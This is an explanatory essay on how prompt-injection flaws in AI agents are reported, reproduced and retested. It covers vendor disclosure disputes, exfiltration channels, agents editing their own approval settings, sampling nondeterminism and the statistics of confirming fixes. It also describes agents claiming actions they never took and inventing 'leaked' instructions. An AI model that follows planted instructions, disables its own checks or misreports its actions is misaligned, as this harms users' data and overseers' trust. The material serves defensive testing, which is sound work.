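Reporters can also leave some details out of what they publish. Rehberger left the exploit text out of his ChatGPT post. He did the same in Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* because those flaws were still unfixed, but he published the text for OpenHands. Withholding the text makes the exploit harder for attackers to copy, but customers then can't run the original exploit themselves.

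### A shopping assistant without a name

Rein Security, which sells security products, also withheld the product's name. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports that Rein found flaws in a major retailer's assistant on 12 March 2026 and told the retailer the next day. Rein published on 16 July, 125 days after its report, and said the retailer had still not fixed the flaws. It gave legal reasons for not naming the retailer.

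Rein says the assistant's product comparison feature could fetch pages an attacker controlled, and that the app's search field had weaker filtering than its chat. From there, Rein says, it learned about the assistant's internal instructions and tools, and finally ran code on the system behind the assistant.

Readers can't check any of this. Shoppers don't know whether they use the assistant, and other researchers can't try to reproduce the attack. The claim about running code is the most serious and needs the most evidence, because a language model can produce convincing command output without running anything. A request from the retailer's system to a server Rein controlled would be much better proof. Rein also found Google Maps keys in the app's traffic, but apps often carry such keys by design, and the harm one could do depends on its restrictions.

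The "not remediated" status is just as hard to check. The article doesn't give the retailer's reply or the date of Rein's last test. The retailer can't publicly dispute the account without identifying itself, and if it fixes the flaws, outsiders won't know that this case is closed.

Rein argues that companies need to monitor what an agent does, because filters that inspect only its input and output miss attacks like this one. The argument is reasonable, and the Comet and Copilot cases give it some support. But Rein has a commercial interest in the conclusion and chose both the target and the details it released. The report gives companies a good reason to test their own shopping assistants, but it is weak evidence about whether other companies' assistants have the same flaw.

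### When the vendor says it is a known limit

Vendors give several reasons for not treating a successful injection as a vulnerability, one of which is that they have already warned users. Rehberger's conference slides, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Embrace The Red, 2025), record that Anthropic closed his report about its computer-using agent as "Informative" because its disclaimer covered the risk. OpenAI closed his report on Codex, its cloud coding agent, as "Not Applicable" on the day it arrived. OpenAI's reason isn't public, but Codex has no internet access by default, and its documentation warns people who turn that access on.

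AWS's bulletin emphasizes the user's actions more. It says the Amazon Q attacks need an open chat and "intentional access to a malicious file", and it recommends that customers choose their own controls under a shared responsibility model. Brennan compares the risk to installing software from strangers, which developers do every day. He says OpenHands had seen demonstrations but no real attack, and that an agent won't normally seek out untrusted pages on its own.

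Rehberger disputes that last point, because in his tests agents readily followed links to an attacker's page. Neither man reports how often agents follow such links. Rehberger argues for publishing because users need the information to protect themselves and decide which risks to accept. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) adds that publicity holds unresponsive vendors accountable.

The case against publishing is that it gives attackers a working method before customers have a fix. This is a good reason to wait while a vendor is working on one, and AWS's request for a delay is consistent with it, since a coordinated announcement gives customers the news and the fix together. The reason is much weaker once the vendor has rejected the report, because there is no fix to wait for. A vendor that says customers already know the risk also has little basis for objecting when someone explains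 how it applies to a particular setting.

I think the argument about known limits is also weaker than vendors want it to be. Nobody can yet make a model reliably ignore planted instructions, but the damage usually depends on something the vendor can change. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* explains that in Codex it was a preset list of 71 permitted domains, including one under which anyone could rent a server. OpenAI could shorten that list without solving prompt injection.

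A vendor can also act on a report that it declines to class as a vulnerability. Tenable (2025) reported an injection flaw in Google's Gemini assistant. Google classed the flaw as an "Abuse Risk" but paid a bounty and withdrew the vulnerable version of the model.

### What a customer can do in the meantime

A security team can protect itself without the exploit text by blocking the harmful effect and testing the block with a harmless action. The team should run the test in a test account with decoy data, and first confirm that the action works there with the block off.

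| Measure | How to test it | What can mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the tool or the unattended mode | Try a harmless version of the action from every place where people can start the agent | The model declines the request, so the block is never tested |
| Cut permissions and disconnect accounts | Use the agent's credentials directly to open a decoy file that should now be out of reach | The agent's menu shows no connection, but an old token still works |
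| Block outgoing channels | Send a made-up secret to a server the team controls, once through each channel | The test covers one channel while another stays open |
| Watch for the effect in the team's own logs | Cause the effect with decoy data and see whether an alert arrives | The log doesn't record that kind of event |

Turning off an unattended mode, such as "Act without asking" in Claude for Chrome, puts a person back in control only if that person reads the approval requests, and Brennan warns that people approve them blindly. Some agents could also turn off approval themselves. Kiro and Amp could both edit the settings that listed which commands needed no approval, so the team should ask the agent to change a harmless entry in its own settings and check that it can't.

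The agent's permissions limit what an attack can reach if every other defense fails. The team should revoke the agent's access at the mail or code service itself, and replace any secret it held while the flaw was open.

Outgoing channels take the most work to test because there are so many of them. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* shows data leaving through typed commands, the agent's browser and images in the chat. Other agents leaked data through DNS lookups, which turn a website's name into a numerical address. A rule that blocks only web traffic won't stop those lookups. The tester can run the command by hand inside the agent's environment so that a refusal by the model doesn't block the test. The image test has to run in the user's own chat window because the image request may start there. If the team permits some sites, it should list exact addresses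 and avoid any domain where strangers can rent space.

The mail server and firewall are better sources for monitoring than the agent's own record of its actions, because a vendor may not tell customers when its records are incomplete. Microsoft, for example, did not tell customers about the gaps in Copilot's log. An alert can't retrieve a secret that has already leaked, so it should supplement a block rather than replace one.

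The team should record the flaw as open in its own register, since a scanner may never list it. The entry should include the product and its version (or the date, for a hosted service), the measures in place, the last test of each measure, and the person responsible. The team should repeat the tests whenever the product or its settings change, and can lift the measures once a fix is confirmed.

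## Why the same attack works on one run and fails on the next

GitHub's staff may have failed to reproduce Guan's theft because the model did not act on the hidden text when they tried it. Two people can plant the same text, give the agent the same task and get different results without either making a mistake. The difference can come from the model or the servers that run it, the product around the model, or websites that neither the reporter nor the vendor controls.

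### The random draw

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it scores every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities. Most products then sample the next token, meaning they draw it at random according to those probabilities.

Suppose the mail assistant has just read the planted email and only two tokens can come next, one that begins a summary and one that begins a send request. The summary token's score is one point higher. A setting called temperature determines how much that difference affects the choice. At temperature T, the probability of the send request is 1 / (1 + e^(1/T)).

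| Temperature | Summary | Send request |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The formula doesn't work at temperature zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. A vendor that tests at zero could run this attack a thousand times without a success, while customers whose product runs at temperature 1 lose mail in more than a quarter of runs. But a low temperature isn't safer in general. If a better-written email put the send request one point ahead, the two columns would swap and the attack would work every time at temperature zero.

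Many products also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. A common rule, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set limit. At temperature 1, a limit of 70% would leave only the summary token, because its 73% probability meets the limit. A limit of 75% would keep both tokens, and the attack would again work 27% of the time.

The draw is repeatable in principle because it comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, provide code that loads two copies of a small model on an ordinary processor and gives both the same seed, so they should produce identical text. Hosted models are less repeatable. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that outputs still sometimes differed across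 thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's service, though at only a few positions in the text.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

Without a random draw, the remaining differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

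A model's scores come from huge numbers of such sums. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the arithmetic routines (kernels) split up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The score for a token can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can put the other one ahead, and all the later text then follows from a different token.

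Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that this is the main cause. The post shows that the same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics chip, gives exactly the same result, which counts against the common explanation that the chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. By this account, the server would give identical output if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no user controls what the others send.

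The company asked Qwen3-235B, a large openly available model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company replaced the kernels with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

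The first split made little difference to the meaning, so the experiment doesn't show how often batch size would determine whether an agent forwards someone's mail. If the planted text makes a send request much more likely than anything else, a rounding error won't change the outcome. But an attack that barely works could succeed or fail depending on how busy the server is.

A vendor can remove this cause, but the model will run more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the normal software and 42 seconds with the improved version of the new kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode, built on this work, for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Even then, the vendor has to keep the hardware the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of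 Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the chips can also change the answers. The paper found the problem worse in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps and so give an early difference more text in which to grow.

### Changes in the product around the model

A vendor can change how an agent behaves without changing the model, as Anthropic did three times with Claude Code in March and April 2026. The changes made the product worse at coding and were unrelated to prompt injection, but Anthropic's difficulty reproducing users' complaints is relevant to security reports too.

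On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, because some users had been waiting too long for replies. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that the company restored the old default on 7 April. The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a bug cleared it again on every later turn. The third change, on 16 April, was a standing instruction to be less wordy, which Anthropic removed four days later.

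Anthropic says that each change affected a different share of users on a different schedule, and that neither its own use of the product nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. According to InfoQ (2026), this was partly because staff were using different builds from the public and the clearing bug appeared only in sessions that had been left idle. An analyst who checked a report in a fresh session would have missed that bug every time. A reporter who tried to isolate it by calling the model directly, without Claude Code, would also have missed it, since Anthropic said the changes didn't affect direct access.

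Routing is harder to notice because the user usually can't see which server or model handled a request. A vendor may run one model on several kinds of server, or use different models for different requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One was a routing error, according to InfoQ (2025), and the symptoms and their frequency varied between platforms. If an attack works only on one kind of server, the reporter may see it succeed on a fifth of runs, while an analyst whose requests all go to other servers sees it fail every time.

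Many products also use classifiers, which are separate models that screen text going in or out. If the planted text scores close to a classifier's cutoff, a small change to the page or to the classifier can determine whether the agent receives it. A vendor can switch the classifier off in a test to find out whether the model still follows the planted instructions. If the model does follow them, the protection depends entirely on the screening.

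Stored memory can make one run affect the next. If the assistant saves a note that the email in the first run looked suspicious, the second run starts with a warning that the first didn't have. When a tester runs the attack ten times in one account, the first attempt may influence the results of the other nine.

The table shows who can hold each cause fixed. It draws partly on a list by Hydari and Iqbal, who point out that setting a random seed doesn't keep a web page from changing.

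| What varies | Who can hold it fixed | How, and what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Vendor; the reporter only if the product accepts a seed | Fix the seed, though batch effects remain |
| Batch size | Vendor | Use kernels that ignore batch size, or run the test alone in a batch of fixed size |
| Model version and standing instructions | Vendor; the reporter only if the product offers fixed versions | Keep a copy of both, since a fixed model can still receive new instructions |
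| Routing | Vendor; sometimes the reporter, by choosing a model | Send every test to the same model and type of server |
| Input and output classifiers | Vendor | Record the version and cutoff, and test with screening on and off |
| Stored memory | Both | Use a new account or restore the same saved memory before each run |
| Account settings | Both | Copy the reporter's settings, including defaults they never changed |
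| Web pages and tool replies | Both, for pages they own; neither, for other companies' live sites | The vendor can replay recorded replies in a test |

Holding every condition fixed helps find the cause of a flaw, but it can mislead about the risk. Customers use the product while sampling is random, other users are sending requests and web pages are live. If an attack fails when the vendor fixes the seed, the attack may still work with other seeds.

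### How small differences add up

An agent usually has to take several steps before an attack does any harm. Brave's attack on Comet took four, from looking up the user's email address to posting the login code. If each step worked 80% of the time once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole attack would succeed in only about 41% of runs (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41).

In about 10% of runs, the agent would stop after the third step, when it had read the login code but not posted it. A tester who checked only for the posted code would count these runs as clean.

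A slight change in the model can also look like a partial fix. If the success rate of each step in a four-step attack falls from 80% to 70%, the success rate of the whole attack drops from 41% to 24%. Agents often retry failed steps, which raises the success rate. With one retry per step, also at 80%, each step works 96% of the time and the attack finishes in 85% of runs. A change to the harness that added one retry per step could therefore double the success rate with the same model and planted text.

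### How much agents vary in practice

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation in coding agents. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests to check each repair. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, one of them zero, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 runs.

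The score for a single pass through the 500 problems varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores steadier. It delayed the first difference between two runs, in one combination from a median of the 5th token to the 56th, and changed how well some agents worked. One agent solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, so a vendor that sets the temperature to zero for a cleaner retest may be measuring a different success rate from the one its customers face.

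In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the agent had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole folder and solved the problem.

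Results varied much more on individual problems than the overall scores show. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time, so on more than a third of the problems it both succeeded and failed. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved about 88% at least once and 0.5% every time. The agent was therefore nearly certain to solve some problems and nearly certain to fail on others, and its average score is a poor guide to either group.

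These were ordinary coding tasks, and better agents were more consistent, so the exact figures don't carry over to attacks. But attacks seem to vary in a similar way. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, describes tests of five harmful tasks on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt per attack and 80% with 25. If every attack had worked 57% of the time, 25 attempts would almost certainly have brought the average to 100%, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time. A success rate measured for one harmful task is therefore a poor guide to another, even on the same agent.

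In a smaller study, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting. Each model did each task ten times at temperature 1. The simulated tools always returned the same reply to the same request, so web pages and live tools could not have caused the differences between runs. On a scale where 1 means identical, repeated runs scored 0.87 for the order in which they called tools, but 0.69 for the details they passed to those tools. When runs diverged, they did so in the first two steps 60% of the time.

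Differences in detail between runs rarely made Yagubyan's tasks fail, because many were harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. They would matter more in an attack, where one wrong character in the attacker's address would keep the stolen mail from reaching the attacker, even though the agent had followed the planted instructions.

### When the agent reports something that didn't happen

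It is also common for a failed attack to appear to work. An agent can write "I've forwarded your messages" without calling the send tool, because that sentence is a likely continuation after an instruction to forward mail. A reporter with a screenshot of the message could honestly believe that the attack had worked.

Leaked instructions are another example. A reporter asks the agent to reveal the standing instructions it received from the vendor and gets a page of sensible rules. The model may have copied them from its input, or it may have made up rules typical of such products. Getting the same page twice doesn't show which happened, since a model can repeat an invention. The vendor can compare the page with the real instructions, or add a random string too long for the model to guess and see whether it appears in the answer.

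Security testers knew about both kinds of error before agents were common. In *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, a note for the security company NCC Group, Selvi (2024) showed a planted instruction that failed on the first try and worked when he repeated it. He also warned that models can invent lists of instructions and elaborate on things the attacker mentioned that don't exist. He advised repeating each attack with small variations, then verifying any success. That advice is still right, but he was writing mainly about text replies, and testers can usually check better evidence from an agent than its answer.

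The agent's answer isn't proof that an attack failed, either, as Zenity's attack on Comet showed. Comparing the wording of answers is unreliable even without an attacker. Fewer than 5% of the final answers in Yagubyan's study matched exactly, and he recommends that tests check the tool requests instead.

A tool request is good evidence that the model followed the planted instructions, but it doesn't prove harm, because the harness may have blocked the request or the address may have been wrong. To prove harm, the tester needs to see the result itself, such as a message in the receiving mailbox, a request on the attacker's server, or a changed file. The tester should own that mailbox or server, since a vendor's log can have gaps, as Copilot's did. A different random marker in each run's decoy data shows which run a late message came from.

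## How many runs confirm a flaw or a fix

One run in which decoy mail reaches the tester's server is enough to confirm that a flaw exists, and further runs measure how often the attack works. A run in which the attack fails is much weaker evidence of a fix, because an attack that still works can fail by chance. Testers need to know how many failures in a row could plausibly happen by chance. They can skip this calculation when the fix is in ordinary code, such as Perplexity's block on local files.

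### How often luck produces a clean test

Suppose an attack on the mail assistant succeeds with probability p on each run, and no run affects another. Then n runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 30%, two runs both fail 49% of the time, so an analyst who tries the exploit only twice will miss the flaw about half the time.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the tester needs enough runs to bring (1 − p)^n down to 0.05, where p is the attack's success rate per run and n is the number of runs. So n is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up. For an attack that succeeds 30% of the time, this is −3.00 / −0.357, or 8.4, so the tester needs nine runs.

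| True success rate | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one success | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 30% | 9 | 13 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |

Attacks that rarely succeed take many runs to detect. A tester who plans for an attack that succeeds in 30% of runs and stops after nine has a 63% chance of missing an attack that succeeds in 5% of runs.

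The tester has to choose the number of runs before starting and count every success. Someone who restarts the count after each success will eventually see almost any attack fail many times in a row. If an attack works 10% of the time, it takes about 200 runs on average to get 29 consecutive failures. Restarting the count is fair only if the vendor has changed the product since the previous runs.

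### What zero successes can rule out

After a declared fix, nobody knows p. The tester has n clean runs and wants to know how high the success rate could still be. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the one-sided 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, n clean runs would happen less than 5% of the time.

For most purposes, it is accurate enough to approximate the bound as 3/n. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is almost exactly −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3.

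| Clean runs | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The bound is the highest rate that the retest did not rule out, and the true rate may well be zero. The probability that the fix is good also depends on what else the tester knows, such as whether anyone has read the changed code, so the bound does not mean that the fix has a 95% chance of being good.

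A team can also decide in advance to tolerate one success, but it then needs more runs. One success in 93 runs puts the attack's success rate below 5%, and one in 473 puts it below 1%. Such a result supports the claim that the attack has become rare, but not that the flaw is gone, since the attack still worked once.

These figures assume that the tester notices every success. If the check misses one success in five, dividing the bound by 0.8 corrects for the misses and raises the 14% bound after 20 clean runs to about 17%.

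### Twelve successes in 40 runs, then none in 20

Suppose the vendor and the reporter run an exploit 40 times on the unrepaired mail assistant and it succeeds 12 times. After the vendor declares a fix, the two of them run the same exploit another 20 times under the same conditions, and it never succeeds.

Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small sets of results, measures how easily luck could explain the difference. If the fix had changed nothing, the 12 successes would be scattered at random among all 60 runs. The chance that every one of them landed in the first 40 is

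C(40,12) / C(60,12) ≈ 0.004

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Luck would produce this pattern about four times in a thousand, so the success rate almost certainly fell. Multiplying 0.7 by itself 20 times gives an even smaller figure, 0.0008, but that treats 30% as the exact rate before the fix. With only 40 runs, the true rate could have been as low as 17% or so, and Fisher's test allows for this.

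The test doesn't show why the rate fell, which on a hosted product could be an unrelated update.

Twenty clean runs don't show that the attack's success rate fell to zero. The upper bound is 14%, so the attack might still work one time in seven. The vendor can fairly say that the rate dropped from around 30% to somewhere between zero and 14%. The testers need 59 clean runs in total to lower the bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

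How much clean runs after a fix show depends heavily on the results before it. If the exploit had succeeded in only two of the 40 runs before the fix, both successes would fall in those runs by chance 44% of the time, so the 20 clean runs afterward would be almost no evidence that anything had changed. Outsiders can't collect the earlier runs once a hosted product has changed, and Brave published no counts for Comet.

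The same test helps when a vendor can't reproduce a report. If the reporter saw 12 successes in 40 runs and the vendor's analyst sees none in ten, the probability of that happening with equal success rates is 0.046, which is some evidence that their set-ups differ. If the analyst stops after two runs without a success, the probability is 0.5, which is little evidence of a difference.

### A low success rate and a persistent attacker

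An attacker who can try again doesn't need a high success rate. If the attack still works 14% of the time, ten independent tries give a 78% chance of at least one success. If it works 1% of the time, that chance is 63% after 100 tries and 99.996% after 1,000. Sending 1,000 emails costs next to nothing, and the attacker can spread them across 1,000 employees of one company.

These figures depend on the tries being independent, and real tries often aren't. The differences can favour either side.

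Runs that are too similar can provide less evidence than their number suggests. If the vendor holds the random seed and everything else constant, 20 clean runs are worth little more than one, and after one clean run the upper bound on the flaw's rate is 95%. Stored memory, or requests that all go to the same kind of server, can also make runs too similar.

A calculation that assumes 1,000 identical tries with a fixed p may understate the danger from a skilled attacker, who can see an email fail and change it before the next try. It may also overstate the danger from a clumsy attacker, because the vendor may notice the first hundred emails and block the rest.

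The 1,000 recipients won't all be equally exposed either. Some will have disabled the send tool, and others will never ask for a summary. If the attack works every time on 1% of accounts and never on the rest, the average rate is still 1%, but a thousand tries against one protected account will all fail.

### What repeated attacks have shown

Published tests give some idea of how much assuming independence overstates success over repeated attempts. The last column of the table shows the prediction from (1 − p)^n, where p is the rate on the first attempt.

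| Model | First attempt | After repeated attempts | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

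The first row comes from the five-task study by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the Opus 4.5 results, which come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's system card, its published report on the model's tests and risks. Those figures are for the model without added safeguards. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts fell to 57.1%. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures in the last two rows from the July 2026 system card for Opus 5. Those two rows come from the same benchmark, but the other tests used different attacks and can't be compared with them.

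Every measured figure falls below the prediction, and the gap widens as attempts increase. As the CAISI results suggested, each average probably mixes attacks that sometimes work with attacks that almost never do. A hypothetical mix of two groups fits the Opus 4.5 results quite well. If 37% of attacks never worked and the other 63% worked 7.5% of the time on each try, the average would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100. Other mixtures would fit too, so this doesn't prove that 37% of the attacks were hopeless. But it does show that a success rate that levels off late in a test is poor evidence that the remaining risk is small, because attackers can still use the attacks that work.

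Attackers' success rate against Opus 5 is ten times higher after 15 attempts than after one. CAISI concluded that results from several attempts may give a more realistic picture of the risk when an attacker can easily try repeatedly. An attempt in these benchmarks may use a new text, though, in which case the figures measure an attacker's persistence more than how reliably one exploit works.

Anthropic has released stronger models since July. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls that model the company's most robust to date on the external injection benchmark, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test in the card.

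A percentage is easy to misread without the number of attempts behind it. According to Schneier on Security, attackers got past OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts on the benchmark used for Opus 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports an average of 3.77% for the same model in OpenAI's own indirect tests. Both figures can be right, because the second counts single attempts and comes from different attacks. TechRepublic adds that 3.77% is not the probability of a breach in a customer's product.

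A result of zero successful attacks is also easy to misread. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser test scenarios, which puts the upper bound at 2.3% of scenarios. That figure would be right if Anthropic had drawn the scenarios at random from everything its users do, which no tester can manage. Extra attempts within a scenario give the tester more evidence about that scenario, but none about scenarios outside the test.

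A vendor can run large tests of this kind. In earlier browser tests, Anthropic gave an attacker that adapted to the model 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 7.6% of the time with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones, and Anthropic based each rate in the comparison on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. The difference is far larger than chance would explain, even if attempts in the same environment resemble one another. But at a 1.4% success rate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would still have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

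### OpenAI's 50% rule

A vendor also has to decide how often an attack must work before it accepts a report. OpenAI (2026) set a threshold when it launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. The programme pays for safety problems that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Under its rules, an attacker's text must "reliably hijack" a victim's agent into a harmful action or a leak, and the behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time". ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* adds that researchers must use their own test accounts as victims and that the programme rewards bugs OpenAI can fix rather than requests for general improvement.

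OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many runs the reporter or the analyst should make. That matters most for attacks near the threshold.

| True success rate | Chance of 5 or more successes in 10 runs | Chance of 20 or more in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | Under 1% |
| 40% | 37% | 13% |
| 50% | 62% | 56% |
| 60% | 83% | 93% |
| 70% | 95% | Over 99% |

A flaw that reproduces exactly 50% of the time meets OpenAI's rule, but it gives fewer than five successes in ten runs 38% of the time, so a valid report could be rejected by chance. More runs make it much easier to tell a 30% rate from a 70% rate, but they don't help at exactly 50%, where the outcome stays close to a coin toss. A vendor could avoid most disputes by publishing the number of runs and repeating the test whenever the result is close to half.

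The threshold makes sense for sorting reports. If an attack works half the time, an analyst who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once, whereas a 5% attack takes 59 runs for a similar chance. A bounty team with hundreds of reports can't run each one 59 times by hand. The rule also discourages reporters from sending a screenshot of a single lucky run and gives them a reason to improve an unreliable exploit before they submit it. After a repair, a few runs will show whether it has had any effect.

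An attack's success rate alone doesn't measure its risk, and OpenAI doesn't claim that it does. The danger from a hijack also depends on how many times an attacker can try it and how much harm each success does. An attack that works 5% of the time and copies a company's files is worse than one that works 60% of the time and sends a harmless message. Of CAISI's five tasks, the one that stole a large amount of data had a low success rate, but CAISI warned against dismissing it for that reason.

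The measured success rate also depends on the reporter's wording as much as on the product. Zenity rewrote its calendar invitation until it worked reliably on Comet. A reporter whose attack works 20% of the time may have found the same weakness but spent less time on the text. If the vendor rejects that report, someone else could still refine the attack until it works reliably.

The bounty's threshold is least suitable for testing a fix. A change that cut a hijack's success rate from 60% to 40% would bring it below the threshold, but an attacker would still need only two or three emails. A vendor can sensibly use one threshold for accepting reports and a much lower one for confirming fixes.

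### One planted text tests only one planted text

Three hundred clean runs of the same planted email put the success rate for that email below 1%, but the result doesn't extend to other emails. A narrow filter, of the kind Perplexity may have added to Comet, would block that email in all 300 runs and still let a reworded version through.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt to each one and had plenty of computing time. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers out of a model. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, usually after testing a fixed collection of known attacks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, kept the original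 test conditions where it could. It also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two that gave the model extra guidance about which text to trust had let through as few as 1% of the known attacks, but adapted attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. For a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adapted attacks succeeded 71% of the time against the best of four detectors. Another defence relied on a check hidden from the attacker, but attacks still succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the check, and 95% with it. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated attacks succeeded in 69% of cases and the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

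These rates don't predict how often an ordinary malicious email will work, because Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, with no realistic limit on cost. They warn against comparing the defences with one another, since the tests differed, and say detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attacks. But a few more runs of the old attacks would not reveal a gap as large as the one between 1% and 95%. Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation should try as hard as possible to break a defence, and that even failing to break it doesn't prove it is robust.

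The team also checked successful attacks by hand, because the models that researchers often use to score results can also be fooled. In a retest, ten false successes would make a good fix look useless, and a bad fix would pass if the scoring missed a few real successes.

CAISI found a similar gap on a single model. The strongest existing attack on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked 11% of the time. After CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for that model, the strongest worked 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on one set of user requests and measured them on another, so the attacks weren't just fitted to the requests used to test them. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings.

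VentureBeat applies the same distinction to two published figures. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks, while Anthropic reported that an attacker adapting in real time succeeded in 31.5% of attempts on its browser agent before safeguards were applied. The tests differ too much for these figures to show which product is safer.

### What a set of variants adds

A vendor can test variants of the reported attack without organising a 500-person competition for every bug report. Suppose a fix blocks the original email and 80% of possible rewordings, the remaining 20% still work 30% of the time, and the testers have time for 60 runs.

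| How they spend 60 runs | Chance of finding that the fix is incomplete |
|---|---|
| Original email, 60 times | 0% |
| 6 variants, 10 times each | 73% |
| 20 variants, 3 times each | 94% |
| 60 variants, once each | 98% |

Trying more variants finds the gap more often than repeating a few of them. With 20 variants run three times each, each variant has a 20% chance of being a kind that still works, and one that does has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance that none of the 20 succeeds is therefore (1 − 0.13)^20, or about 6%.

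Sixty different emails would be slightly better in theory, but writing 60 that really differ is hard, and a single run per email gives a poor estimate of which ones are dangerous. A reasonable compromise is to try many variants a few times each, then repeat any that succeed. The original email still needs its own runs for comparison with the rate before the fix.

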